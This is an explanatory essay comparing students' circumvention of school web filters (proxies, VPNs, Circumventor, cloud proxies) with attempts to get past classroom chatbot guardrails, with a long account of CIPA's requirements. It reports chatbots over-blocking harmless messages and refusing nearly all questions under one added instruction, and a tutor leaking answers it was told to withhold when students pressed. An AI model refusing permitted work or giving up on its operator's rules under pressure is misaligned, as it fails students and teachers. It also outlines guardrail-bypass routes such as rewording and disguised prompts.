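# What the history of school web filters predicts about students getting past the guardrails of classroom chatbots

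## School web filters and classroom chatbots

A school web filter is software on a school's network or devices that decides which web pages a student may open. In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) makes filtering a condition of certain federal funds, including the E-rate programme's discounts on internet access for schools and libraries. Students have been getting round the filters for about as long as schools have had them. A classroom chatbot is a newer kind of program that replies to whatever a student types, and schools offer it as a tutor or assistant. The restrictions on what it will say are called guardrails. Students try to get past these too, and the question is how well the history of web filters predicts what will happen with chatbots.

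Schools are having to make decisions about chatbots with little evidence to guide them. Google made its Gemini chatbot available to students of all ages in August 2026, and *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) found schools struggling to decide whether to permit it. By November Google was planning an on/off switch for AI, which leaves the choice to schools, according to *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026). Chatbots already give students feedback on their work in some districts, but *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (Gaines, 2026) found extremely little research on how AI can help students. Students were also still getting past web filters, according to *Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content and games* (Mader, 2026), in which one interviewee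 likened the problem to a hydra that the local district could not control.

### Filters and the ways round them

When a student requests a web page, the filter first checks the address against its lists, typically a database that sorts websites into categories. It then either lets the request through or shows a notice that the page is blocked. Some filters run on the school's network equipment, while others run in the browser on a student's school account and keep working at home. Schools block pornography, games, social media, sites that help students cheat, and sites for getting around the filter.

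That last category exists because students can get around an address-based filter by going through an intermediary. A proxy is an intermediate server that fetches a blocked page for the student, so the filter registers only a visit to the proxy. In the 2000s, a public website that did this was usually called an anonymiser. The student typed the forbidden address into a box on the site and read the page there. A VPN, or virtual private network, sends all of a device's traffic through an encrypted connection, which hides every page from the local filter. Schools respond by blocking the proxy or VPN as well, once somebody notices it. The time to block, meaning the interval between a workaround's first use and its closure, is one of the more useful things to know about any such contest.

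### Where a chatbot's guardrails sit

A classroom chatbot runs on a large language model. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) explains that a developer first trains the model on text from across the web to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse requests that break the developer's policies. The model generates a reply one token at a time, drawing each token according to its probability, so the same question can get different replies. It processes all the text it is given as a single sequence, which usually includes both the school's rules and the student's attempt to get round them.

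Guardrails can sit in three places, and the first is that second stage of training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants its models to put its own instructions first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. A small number of hard rules hold whatever a developer or user writes, but much of the rest is defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. In a school product the vendor is the developer and the student is the user, so in principle the student's instructions always give way when they conflict with the vendor's or OpenAI's. But OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every situation that comes up in real use.

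The written instructions come next. The vendor or the teacher places them ahead of the student's first message, and the student normally doesn't see them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, studied a product that added two sets of instructions to a general model such as GPT-4o. Educational researchers wrote the vendor's prompt, which told the model to act as a tutor and to favour guidance over direct answers. Each teacher then added a prompt for the lesson.

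Instructions of this sort are easy to write and can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) put 299 questions unsuitable for children to six models of early 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 4.3% of them when told only that it was a teaching assistant for children. It refused 56.2% when told to help 12-year-olds with maths, step by step and without giving the answer, and 97.0% when one more sentence told it to answer nothing irrelevant. The researchers credit the first jump to the mention of the child's age, but that version also changed the subject and the teaching method, so the test can't separate the effects of the three changes. The second jump came from a sentence about relevance, not safety. When the researchers added an explicit reminder to keep replies safe and suitable for a 12-year-old, refusals fell to 89.3%. One model,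 a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, never refused more than 22.4% under any wording. All six models are now old and their refusal rates are out of date, but the results still show that one sentence can make a large difference and that it would have been hard to guess which one.

The last place to put a guardrail is outside the model, in a separate program that checks the text going in or coming out. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lists OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard among the widely deployed examples. Khanmigo, the non-profit Khan Academy's tutor, has one of these checkers. According to Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?*, it checks for profanity, threats, sexual content, bullying and references to self-harm. It also sometimes flags appropriate messages, which is over-blocking (refusing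 or blocking material that the rule was not meant to cover). When the checker flags something, an adult connected to the child's account automatically gets an email, according to Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*

The school vendor Skill Struck passes students' messages through OpenAI's moderation program before they reach Claude, Anthropic's model. Skill Struck's *FAQ* tells teachers that the program may block a message about horror or monsters that Claude would accept, and that rewording the message or adding some educational context will probably get it through. The advice is meant to help students who have done nothing wrong, but rewording presumably also works for some messages from students who are trying to get around the program.

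There is a theoretical reason to expect this. A checker has to be fast and use little computing power, so it can analyse a message only superficially, while the model behind it can work out at length what the message is asking for. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many failures to this mismatch. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no efficient checker of incoming messages can work, because an adversary can easily construct harmful messages that no such checker can tell from harmless ones. The proof shows only that such models exist. Whether a 14-year-old can find the words to defeat a particular school's product has to be tested by experiment, and researchers have begun to run such experiments with trojanised prompts, which disguise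 requests for forbidden content as innocent schoolwork.

### Keeping things out and holding answers back

Classroom guardrails have two purposes. One is to block harmful content, as CIPA requires school web filters to do. The other is to withhold answers so that students do the thinking themselves. The UK government's product safety standards for schools in England, *Generative AI* (2025), have covered both since an update in January 2026. Under these standards, products should block harmful material throughout a conversation, including across languages and common misspellings, and resist "jailbreaking", or attempts to defeat their guardrails. By default, they should also offer hints first and give final answers or full solutions only after the learner has made a genuine attempt.

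Some products cover both harmful content and answer-giving in a single paragraph of instructions, but the two guardrails fail in different ways. Instructions for hurting someone are dangerous whenever they appear, while the answer to a fractions problem is harmless and is withheld only because of timing. A checker that looks for bad content therefore won't flag the answer, and training a model never to solve fractions would make it much less useful to everybody else. Products therefore rely mostly on written instructions to withhold answers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says that ChatGPT's study mode runs on custom instructions, acknowledges that this causes some inconsistent behaviour, and says that OpenAI intends to train the behaviour into its models later. Khan Academy has also relied on prompt design to prevent direct answers, according to the webinar summary in AI for Education's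 *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*. Because this guardrail is supposed to lift once the student has tried, something has to judge whether the attempt was real. This makes it harder to define answer leakage, a tutor's disclosure of a solution it was told to withhold.

Liu and colleagues collected 94 prompts that teachers wrote for classroom chatbots during a pilot in Washington state in spring 2025. In the pilot, 16 teachers ran chatbot activities with 878 middle and high school students. Only 29.8% of the prompts contained any guardrail. The most common, "no direct answers", appeared in 18 prompts, or 19.6% (a figure that fits a base of 92, excluding two prompts with no usable content). Nine prompts asked for a respectful tone, one mentioned academic integrity, and none had more than one kind of guardrail.

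The other seven in ten activities still had some protection, because the vendor's underlying prompt already discouraged direct answers. Teachers knew this, and Liu and colleagues take the fact that some repeated the rule anyway as a sign that they didn't trust one prompt to be enough. Those teachers may have been right, since the chatbot gave a final answer in 16.2% of conversations without the teacher's rule and 7.7% with it. But teachers chose whether to include the rule, so the tasks may also have differed. Another language model did most of the coding, which recorded explicit violations of the teachers' rules in 0.0% of conversations. That is hard to reconcile with final answers in 7.7% of the conversations where the teacher had forbidden them. The paper's explanation is that the answers typically came after a long stretch of guided work. That may be right, but the answer rate looks like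 the safer number to use.

### Bypass and switching

A student who wants something that a restriction forbids can either defeat the restriction or switch to a network or chatbot that doesn't have it. Bypass means defeating the restriction while still using the restricted network or chatbot, as when a student opens a blocked games site through a proxy on a school laptop and the school's own network. With a chatbot, bypass can be as simple as asking again. In the Washington pilot, the chatbot gave the answer in 26.1% of conversations where students asked for it outright ("can you just tell me how much it is") and in 12.5% of other conversations. The association is modest, and some of those answers may have been good teaching after a long struggle, but Liu and colleagues conclude that pressure from students partly shifts the chatbot's behaviour.

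Switching means moving to a device, network or chatbot that lacks the restriction. A student can get around a web filter by opening the blocked games site on a phone with its own data connection, or get around a classroom chatbot's guardrails by opening another chatbot. Teachers in the same pilot described students who failed to get answers out of the classroom tutor and then pasted in answers from elsewhere, such as ChatGPT.

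The distinction matters because bypassing and switching need different remedies. A vendor can fix a bypass by improving the guardrail. Switching leaves the guardrail intact, and a stricter tutor may well lead more students to switch, as the students with their pasted answers suggest. Some products make switching easy. For example, a student can turn off ChatGPT's study mode in the middle of a conversation, which OpenAI presents as a feature. By contrast, the English standards in *Generative AI* call for friction, or a teacher's approval, before a learner can move from a coaching mode to one where full solutions are easier to get.

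### Whether filters are a fair precedent

School web filters are a useful precedent for classroom chatbots because much of the situation is the same. The users are children in the same schools, where a few adults watch many screens. The motives overlap as well. The two teachers whom Khoo and colleagues interviewed about a chatbot in science lessons described curiosity about sex, pranks, and far more inappropriate questions when children worked alone than in groups. Most of this would have been familiar to anyone running a school network in 2005. Wanting help with homework is probably a stronger motive than it used to be, because a student can wait until the end of the day to play a game, but a student with homework due wants the answer right away, and the tutor is designed to withhold it.

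Chatbot guardrails differ technically from web filters, though, in ways that could undermine the comparison. A filter blocks or allows existing web addresses, and normally treats an address the same way each time. A proxy therefore tends to work for every student in the school until the school blocks it, and then for none of them. A chatbot generates a new reply each time, so the same prompt may get past the guardrail once and fail the next time, and students can rephrase a blocked request in endless ways. The guardrail is also part of the vendor's service rather than the school's network and, according to *Generative AI*, should work on any device, including a student's own phone, as long as the student signs in through the school's account. Students can get past many filters by switching devices, but they have to switch accounts or chatbots to avoid a guardrail in the same way.

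Some parts of the filter record are therefore more likely than others to apply to chatbots. Students and schools mainly determine how many students try to get around the restrictions, how a trick spreads through a school, and when students give up and use a phone instead. How long a workaround lasts depends much more on the technology, so predictions about that have to rely mostly on evidence from chatbots.

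## What the law requires of schools

Because CIPA only attaches a condition to federal money, a school that turns the money down can leave its connection unfiltered. Most of the money comes through E-rate, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, set up in 1997. E-rate takes between 20% and 90% off a school's bill for internet access and for the wiring and Wi-Fi inside the building, with the largest discounts for the most disadvantaged schools. A district with an 80% discount on a $100,000 bill would lose $80,000 a year by refusing the condition. E-rate is now the fifth-largest source of federal funding for schools, according to Meltzer (2026), in *Trump’s support for AI in schools could be undercut ...*

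The U.S. Congress's *Children's Internet Protection Act* sets a similar condition for schools that don't take E-rate discounts, and that condition is still in the U.S. Code under *Internet safety*. These schools can't spend certain federal education grants on internet access, or on computers for using it, unless they have a safety policy that includes a filter. A school that pays for both without E-rate discounts or those grants doesn't have to filter under either condition.

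### What a school certifies

The FCC issued rules implementing the Act in April 2001, in *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2001). Each year, a school that wants discounts ticks one of three boxes on a form to certify that it complies, that it is taking steps to comply by the following year, or that the Act doesn't apply because it takes discounts only on telecommunications services. Since 2011, the second option has been open only to schools in their first year of E-rate. The FCC estimated that ticking the box would take no more than a minute. Some commenters on the draft rules objected that the preparation took far longer, and the FCC replied that Congress, not the FCC, required the preparation.

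A school that ticks the first box certifies that it enforces an internet safety policy that includes a "technology protection measure". The FCC's rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Children’s Internet Protection Act certifications required from recipients of discounts* (2011), defines this as a specific technology, in practice a web filter, that blocks or filters internet access to the material the Act covers.

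The filter has to block three classes of picture. It must block obscene images and child pornography for everybody, including staff, but it must block images that are "harmful to minors" only when a minor is using the computer. A minor here is anyone under 17, so many students in their last year of school fall outside this rule. An image is harmful to minors if it appeals to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion, shows sexual acts or genitals in a way that is patently offensive for that age group, and lacks serious value for minors. All three classes are about sex, and the Act doesn't require a school to block violence, gambling, games, social media or sites that help with cheating.

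An administrator can switch the filter off for an adult doing research or anything else lawful, but the E-rate rule has no such provision for students.

The safety policy also has to address students' access to "inappropriate" material, their safety in email and chat rooms, hacking, and the disclosure of their personal information. The school board or another local authority decides what is inappropriate, and no federal agency may set criteria for that decision or review it. Before adopting the policy, the school has to give public notice and hold at least one public meeting.

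Schools, unlike libraries, must also monitor what minors do online. Congress specified that CIPA doesn't require tracking an identifiable person's internet use, but it never defined monitoring. A teacher who walks around the computer room might satisfy the duty, and so might software that reads every message a student types. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked for a clarification in 2022. In a June 2026 notice, the FCC was still inviting comments on what "monitoring" means.

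Congress added a teaching duty in the Protecting Children in the 21st Century Act of 2008. Since July 2012, schools' safety policies have had to provide for teaching students about appropriate online behaviour, including how to deal with other people on social networks and in chat rooms, and what to do about cyberbullying. The Act doesn't require schools to explain why the filter is there or why students shouldn't get round it, though they could.

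### No test of whether the filter works

Some commenters in 2001 wanted schools to certify that their filters were effective. The FCC refused, saying that the Act didn't require this and that it would add to the burden on schools. A large majority of commenters had warned that no filter on the market could block everything the Act covered, and they wanted protection against being accused of false statements. The FCC presumed that Congress hadn't meant to penalise a school that acted in good faith and made reasonable use of available technology.

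Other commenters proposed that schools count attempts to reach prohibited pictures, the filter's successes and failures, and acceptable material blocked by mistake. The FCC turned this down too, again because the Act didn't call for it. As a result, tens of thousands of schools have certified compliance year after year, but the certifications don't show how often students got past the filters.

A school that knowingly breaks its certification has to repay its discounts for the period the certification covers. But the FCC said it was reasonable to presume that schools would comply, and that it would "rarely, if ever, be called upon to look beyond that certification".

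The rule also doesn't require schools to defeat circumvention, and it doesn't mention proxies, anonymisers or VPNs. Two of its requirements come close. The safety policy has to address "unauthorized access, including so-called 'hacking'", but a school can do that by writing a sentence that forbids it. The school also has to enforce the operation of the filter while students use its computers. Arguably, a school isn't doing this if it knows that half of a class is using a proxy and does nothing. Given the FCC's position on good faith, that argument would probably fail against a school that had bought an ordinary filter and kept it up to date. The meaning of "unauthorized access" is also unsettled. The June 2026 notice raises the possibility that it covers a student who scrolls through social media instead of doing research, or one who stays on a computer for longer than the policy allows.

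The FCC also applies CIPA only to devices that the school or library owns. A student's own phone can use the school's Wi-Fi without any filtering, and the school can still truthfully certify that it complies. When Congress passed the Act, few students brought anything to school that could go online. The FCC asked about extending the duty in 2013 and 2023. In 2026 it asked whether the Act is best read as covering every device on the network and whether schools should have to filter at network level. An extension would bring filtering to students' phones on the school's Wi-Fi, but not to phones using their own data connections.

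### The library case

The best-known lawsuits over CIPA concerned public libraries. In March 2001, library groups and others filed two suits in federal court in Philadelphia, one led by the American Library Association and the other by Multnomah County Public Library in Oregon. In May 2002, a three-judge panel held that CIPA's conditions on public libraries were unconstitutional because filters blocked a large amount of speech that adults were entitled to read.

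The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2003, in *United States v. American Library Association*, by six votes to three. Four of the six justices reasoned that librarians have always chosen what to stock, and that Congress may decide what its subsidies pay for. Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer agreed with the result on narrower grounds and gave weight to how easily an adult could have a site unblocked. Neither ruling concerned the school provisions, which stayed in force throughout, including the year when the library conditions were suspended. It is therefore a mistake to cite the case as a ruling on school filtering. A challenge to the school provisions would probably have been harder to win, since courts generally give schools more control over what children read in class than they give the government over what adults read.

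The funding condition leaves a real choice. In the years after Congress passed the Act, about a third of US public libraries gave up their E-rate money to avoid installing filters.

### Does certification distort what schools buy?

Critics of this kind of law can argue that a school required to have a filter, but not to show that it works, will buy whatever product makes certification easiest. They can add that the school will set the filter to block more than Congress required, because it might lose its discounts for blocking too little but faces no penalty for blocking too much.

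The rules are consistent with the claim about buying. A filter that students defeat within a day meets the certification requirement as well as one that holds for a year. The Act prohibits schools from using E-rate discounts to buy the filter itself, and in 2001 the FCC rejected several requests to get around the prohibition. The filter therefore competes for money with everything else a school buys, and the law gives no credit for spending more on a better one. In 2026 the FCC noted that many schools and libraries base their safety policies on templates or rely on them entirely, and it questioned whether the templates meet even the minimum requirements. The same notice cites a 2023 report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, in which teenagers described seeing pornography during the school day, some of it on school-owned devices. So a certified filter can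 fail to do the one thing the Act requires of it. None of this is direct evidence of how districts choose between products. Some of them surely test filters carefully before buying, but they would be doing so for reasons other than certification.

The evidence for the claim about over-blocking is weaker. Schools do block more than the Act requires, since games and social media are outside all three classes of picture. In 2011 the FCC ruled that Facebook and MySpace were not in themselves harmful to minors, so a school could leave them open and keep its discounts. But fear of losing money doesn't explain the extra blocking well, because the FCC has announced that it will hardly ever check. Complaints from parents are a more immediate worry for head teachers, and would be even without CIPA. Schools also block games because students play them in lessons. Congress invited some of the extra blocking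 by telling school boards to decide for themselves what was inappropriate.

The cleanest test would compare schools that have the mandate with similar schools that don't, and the FCC may end up making that comparison possible. In a 2026 notice, it asked whether E-rate has achieved its purpose and should end, and whether schools would keep filtering if it did. INCOMPAS, a trade association for communications companies, told the FCC that ending the funding would remove the duty to filter. That is slightly overstated, because the parallel condition in the U.S. Code applies to schools without E-rate discounts and would still require filtering at those that spend the relevant grants on computers or internet access. Most of the others would probably keep their filters anyway, because parents would still expect them to.

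### Whether CIPA reaches a chatbot's words

CIPA's filtering duty covers "visual depictions", and a chatbot mostly produces text. The definition of "harmful to minors" covers only pictures, images and other visual depictions. For "obscene", the Code of Federal Regulations refers to a section of the federal criminal code that deals with visual depictions and expressly excludes "mere words". A school's filter could therefore let a chatbot write a sexually explicit story for a 12-year-old on a school laptop and still meet the Act's requirements. Instructions for making a weapon also fall outside the duty because they are neither visual nor sexual.

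A student who gets an obscene image from a chatbot on a school computer has reached it through the internet, and the law's definitions don't distinguish between pictures made by people and pictures made by programs. On a plain reading, the school therefore needs some technology that guards against such images. A filter that checks only the chatbot's address can block the whole service, but if it allows the service, it can't control which images the chatbot generates.

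Other parts of the Act aren't limited to pictures. Schools must monitor "the online activities of minors", which surely include typing questions to a chatbot. So schools probably have to monitor students' use of chatbots, even though they don't have to filter the text that comes back. The local decision about what material is inappropriate can also cover text. The teaching duty fits chatbots less well, because it concerns interaction with "other individuals", and a chatbot isn't an individual. No part of CIPA deals with a chatbot tutor that gives away the answers to homework.

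The FCC's questions about CIPA in a June 2026 notice cover phones, social media, screen time and the age at which protection should stop, but not whether a school has to filter what a chatbot writes. In the notice's discussion of E-rate and CIPA, the FCC mentions AI only as something for schools to use or teach. It cites an executive order that aims to equip teachers to use AI in their classrooms, and a priority the Department of Education adopted in April 2026 on giving young people opportunities to learn to use AI. It also asks how good a connection schools need for AI tools.

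E-rate discounts don't cover applications, so schools can't use them to buy chatbots. Congress could still attach a condition about chatbots to the discounts, since it already requires schools that take them to use web filters, which the discounts don't cover either.

### Who decides instead

No federal rule governs what a classroom chatbot may write, so the decision falls to states, districts and vendors. A 2024 Tennessee law requires school boards to adopt a policy on the use of AI by students and staff, and Ohio's 2025 budget act gave districts until July 2026 to do the same. Ohio also told its education department to write a model policy for districts to use if they choose. These laws resemble the safety-policy part of CIPA more than the filtering part, because a district can comply by adopting a document. If the history of CIPA is a guide, many districts will adopt the model with few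 changes.

Vendors' decisions have had more immediate effects. When Google opened Gemini to students of all ages, for example, it left schools to decide whether to allow it. CIPA gives school boards similar discretion, but Congress set a minimum that every participating school must meet. With Gemini, the only minimum common to all schools is whatever Google builds in, which Google can change.

Unlike CIPA, the product safety standards set by England's education department call for chatbots to resist jailbreaking. The standards also cover school accounts on a student's own phone, whereas the FCC interprets CIPA as covering only devices the school owns.

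The standards are guidance, and a school that ignores them doesn't lose a subsidy. Someone also has to decide how much resistance to jailbreaking is enough. Still, a supplier that wants to meet the standards has to try to jailbreak its own product or pay someone else to try. Filter companies have never had that reason to test their products under CIPA.

The difference would matter more for chatbots than it did for filters. In the MinorBench tests, changing only the written instructions took one model from refusing almost nothing to refusing almost everything. A school using either version could truthfully certify that its chatbot had a guardrail.

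### What to expect with and without a mandate

Classroom chatbots are likely to over-block too, whether or not Congress acts. Khanmigo's checker flags some appropriate messages, and Skill Struck warns teachers that its moderation program may stop a harmless message about monsters, though no federal law requires either company to check text. This is also some evidence that CIPA didn't cause most of the over-blocking by web filters, since fear of complaints is reason enough for a company or school to be cautious.

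The shortage of data is also likely to recur with chatbots. CIPA never required schools to count how often students bypassed filters, and no federal rule requires chatbot vendors to publish how often students get past guardrails. Vendors could count bypasses much more easily than schools could, because the attempts pass through the vendors' own systems.

Web filters became nearly universal in schools because E-rate funding gave schools a strong reason to install one, however weak. Chatbot guardrails have no equivalent funding, so they will probably vary much more from one school to the next, and a student who finds one chatbot strict may have a laxer one available on the same laptop. If Congress copied CIPA's wording and required schools to certify that their chatbots have guardrails, schools might buy products just to comply. Vendors would have a strong reason to meet the certification requirement,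 but schools would have little reason to ask how long the guardrails would withstand a determined student. A condition modelled on the English standards would at least require schools to consider this when choosing a product.

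## How web filters block pages and how students get past them

CIPA requires schools to block certain pictures, but the filters on sale when the Act took effect couldn't recognise pictures. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled on CIPA's library conditions in 2002. It considered evidence from three leading filter companies and found that none of them used image recognition. Their products blocked pages mostly based on their addresses. Filter makers have since added other checks, and students have found ways round most of them, usually by requesting an address that the filter's rules allowed.

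### One request, step by step

Suppose a student on a school laptop tries to open a page on a games site. To connect, the laptop needs the site's numeric address (its IP address), which it looks up by name in the Domain Name System (DNS). A school can run its own DNS server that withholds the addresses of forbidden sites. The lookup includes the name of the site but not the page, so at this step the school can only block or allow the whole site.

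*2007 Circumvention Landscape Report* (Roberts, Zuckerman and Palfrey, 2009), a study of tools for getting past government censorship, points out that a laptop can avoid this block by using a DNS server other than the school's. The school's network can still refuse to connect to the site's numeric address, but a hosting company may put hundreds of websites on one address, and blocking one of them this way blocks the rest.

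The next step is the category list. The District Court found that the companies' lists held between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses, which the makers of the four products in evidence sorted into 30 to 40 categories. The school chose which categories to block and could add or remove addresses on its own copy. It couldn't read the company's full list, which was a trade secret.

The companies compiled their lists by searching the web for likely pages, following links, and going through newly registered domain names and customers' logs. Software then sorted the pages by their wording, and a person usually checked the result. One company had 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day waiting to be categorised, at most 2% of the about 1.5 million pages the public web was adding each day. A new address, or one that no known page linked to, was therefore unlikely to be on any list, and a filter that blocks only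 listed addresses lets such a page through. The companies also rarely rechecked a page after categorising it unless somebody asked, and students were still taking advantage of this in 2026.

Some filters also apply keyword rules, which search the request or the page for forbidden words. A keyword rule can block one page and leave the rest of the site open. It needs far more computing power than a list because the filter has to read everything that passes through, not just the destination. It misses words that appear only in an image, and it does not work on encrypted text.

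Most web traffic is now encrypted. When a page's address begins with "https", the browser and the site scramble what they send each other so that nothing in between, including a school's network filter, can read it. If a student opens a large video site, the filter can identify the site but can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from a video of somebody playing a game.

Even the name of a site is getting harder for filters to read. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) describes how filters have had to switch from one clue to another. After browsers began encrypting DNS lookups, filters could still read the site's certificate, the electronic document that proves its identity, until a new version of the encryption protocol hid that too. Filters then relied on the server name, which the browser sends unencrypted in its opening message. In March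 2026 the internet's standards body published a way to encrypt the server name as well. The standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), calls the name "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted". When the new standard is used, a network filter may be able to tell only which hosting company a student has connected to.

Campling and colleagues' paper is a working draft, and two of its authors work for Broadcom, which sells network security products. But the two papers agree on what the standard hides, and differ only over whether a network operator who wants to read the server name is an attacker or someone with a job to do. A school can turn the feature off on laptops it manages, or strip the necessary information out of DNS replies so that browsers fall back to sending the name unencrypted. Students' own devices on the school's Wi-Fi are harder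 to filter, because many schools do it by reading the server name and can't change the devices' settings.

A school that wants to see more than the site's name can decrypt the traffic. The filter sits between the laptop and the site, presents its own certificate to the laptop, decrypts and reads the traffic, then encrypts it again and sends it on. This lets it check individual pages, search terms and text. The laptop has to trust the filter's certificate, so Google's *Set up TLS (or SSL) inspection on Chrome devices* tells administrators to get one from their filter provider. According to a support page from the filter company Securly, popular sites show privacy errors on devices without the certificate, and users conclude that the internet is "broken".

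Decryption creates a security risk. *An Extensive Evaluation of the Internet's Open Proxies* (2018) found that schools' proxies replaced websites' certificates with their own, even when the originals had expired or been revoked. If a school's computers trusted the replacements, students would get no warning that the site's own certificate was invalid.

The last check can happen on the laptop itself. A program called an agent, often a browser extension, examines the page after the browser has decrypted and displayed it. Encryption therefore doesn't block the agent, but it works only where the school can install it and stop students from removing it. Roberts and colleagues noted that a student could escape a filter built into one browser by installing another, so the school has to control what software the laptop will run.

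### Public anonymisers and proxies at home

Students were getting past filters before CIPA existed. In 1996, 17-year-old Bennett Haselton founded Peacefire, a group opposed to filtering, partly to help high school students find tools to bypass it. According to Roberts and colleagues, hundreds of simple proxy websites were already running.

Filter companies responded by adding anonymisers to their block lists. In 2002 one filter had a category called "Remote Proxies" and another had "Anonymizers/Translators". The District Court called these sites "loophole" sites, along with translation services and the saved copies of pages that search engines keep, because they all display a page under an address other than its own. Filter companies often blocked such sites entirely. Leaving one open let users reach the entire web through it, but blocking it also blocked the harmless pages, which were the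 great majority.

Strangers had to be able to find an anonymiser, so a filter company could find it in the same way and block it. A proxy that only a few friends knew about didn't have this problem, but only experts could set one up until Haselton released a program called Circumventor in 2003.

The US government's International Broadcasting Bureau, which oversaw Voice of America radio, paid for the program because it wanted people in countries such as China and Cuba to be able to read news that their governments blocked. In *Peacefire & VOA need tech help to defeat China Firewall*, Haselton (2003) told Peacefire's members about the contract and asked them to look for flaws. He planned to publish the whole design before building anything, because he assumed Chinese censors would take the finished program apart anyway.

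Circumventor turned an ordinary Windows computer with unfiltered internet access into a proxy. *Anti-Censorship Tool Would Evade Porn Filters* (Trotter, 2003) explained that a student could run the program on a computer at home, enter that computer's address in a browser at school, and have the home computer fetch blocked pages. Locking down the school laptop didn't prevent this, because the laptop needed no new software. The school's filter recorded an encrypted connection to a nearby home, and filter companies had no reason to put that home's address on their blocklists.

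David Burt of N2H2, whose filter many schools used, told Trotter that the company would notice a Circumventor computer if "a substantial number of people" used it, but conceded that someone who set one up for ten friends could probably get round the filter. Haselton tended to emphasise larger numbers. In an interview on the website of the radio station KUNR (2006), he said each installation created an address that could go to hundreds or thousands of people. Both were probably right about what the program could do, but a proxy with thousands of users is close to being a public anonymiser again, and a filter company can find it. The program also sent each new proxy's address to a mailing list unless the owner opted out, which made discovery more likely.

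The official in charge of the project told Trotter that the bureau didn't want to spend taxpayers' money "helping people browse porn". Haselton was happy to help students as well as people living under government censorship. In 2006 he offered to pay people to run Circumventor proxies, and Computerworld quoted his plan to pass the addresses to "victims of totalitarian dictatorships such as China, North Korea, and high school". The software worked the same way for both groups.

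Roberts and colleagues tested Circumventor against filters that blocked numeric addresses, DNS lookups and keywords. It retrieved all ten test sites. On a normal connection, the average wait was 16.2 seconds with it and 6.8 seconds without it. On one site, the proxy failed to rewrite a link to an image, so the browser requested the image directly and without encryption, and the keyword filter detected it. The researchers thought the installation would put most people off. Haselton replied that tens of thousands had installed it, most of them self-described novices, though he didn't say how many were students. When Trotter wrote in May 2003, no reports had surfaced of anyone using it in a school.

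A blocklist couldn't stop small private proxies, but a filter could look for their traffic pattern. Roberts and colleagues suggested watching for a computer that sends nothing but encrypted requests to a single server for a long time. That requires the filter to keep a record of each connection instead of checking each request separately, and in 2009 they knew of no government doing it on a large scale.

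### Encrypted addresses, VPNs and rented servers

Many early school filters didn't check encrypted pages, so a student could open a blocked site by requesting its encrypted version until filter companies closed the gap. EdTech Magazine's *Law Requires Content Filtering on School and Library Networks* (2017) puts this trick first in the history, followed by public proxies and then private ones on cloud servers. The actual order was less clear, and old methods stayed in use alongside new ones. Filter companies were blocking anonymisers by 2002, and Circumventor brought private proxies to home computers a year later.

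Sometimes a filter stopped working without students doing anything. Until Google introduced encrypted search in May 2010, school filters could force on SafeSearch, Google's own screen for explicit results, whatever setting a student had chosen. In eSchool News' *Google's encrypted search creates problems for schools* (2010), technology staff in San Diego's 132,000-student school district explained that their filter couldn't do this for encrypted searches because it couldn't read them. The filter still checked any result a student clicked on, but it could miss a site that was encrypted or too new to be on the list.

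When some schools blocked Google's encrypted search page, they also lost its email, documents and education services, which depended on the same address. Google apologised and moved encrypted search to its own address within weeks, as Girouard (2010) announced in *An update on encrypted web search in schools*. Four years later Google withdrew the unencrypted option that schools had relied on to enforce SafeSearch. In *An update to SafeSearch options for network administrators*, Fitzpatrick (2014) offered a replacement that worked with encryption and reminded schools that they could also set SafeSearch directly on managed devices such as Chromebooks. Classroom chatbots could presumably have the same kind of accident, since a vendor can replace the underlying model for reasons unrelated to schools, and the MinorBench results show how differently two models can respond to the same instructions.

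VPNs hide more than proxy websites do because they also carry email and messages. The filter can detect only the address of the VPN's server and the general pattern of the traffic. According to Roberts and colleagues, most VPN traffic is fairly easy to recognise, but governments hesitate to block it because businesses depend on it. Schools have less reason to hesitate, since few students need a VPN for lessons. Most VPNs also require software, which a school can forbid on its own laptops.

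That probably helps explain why proxy websites have survived alongside VPNs. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024) found numerous YouTube and TikTok videos recommending both. These recommendations aren't evidence of what students actually use.

EdTech Magazine reported that by 2017 students were putting private proxies on cloud servers. This works like Circumventor, but with a rented computer instead of one at home. The address is still too obscure to be on a list, and it now belongs to a large company that also hosts thousands of ordinary websites. The school needs some of those sites, so blocking all of the company's addresses would do far more damage than blocking one house. *How Your Students Are Getting Around the Web Filter?* (2025), by the filter company Linewize, describes a similar trick in which students copied ready-made proxy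 programs on a platform meant for teaching them to code.

### Disguised sites and pages of games

The most detailed recent accounts come from companies that sell filters. In May 2026, Lightspeed Systems' *K-12 Proxy Bypass Has Changed. Here's What We're Doing About It* described three bypass methods while announcing a product to detect them. The company also stated that one in three students has tried to bypass a filter but gave no source, so its account helps identify the methods but is nearly useless for estimating how common they are.

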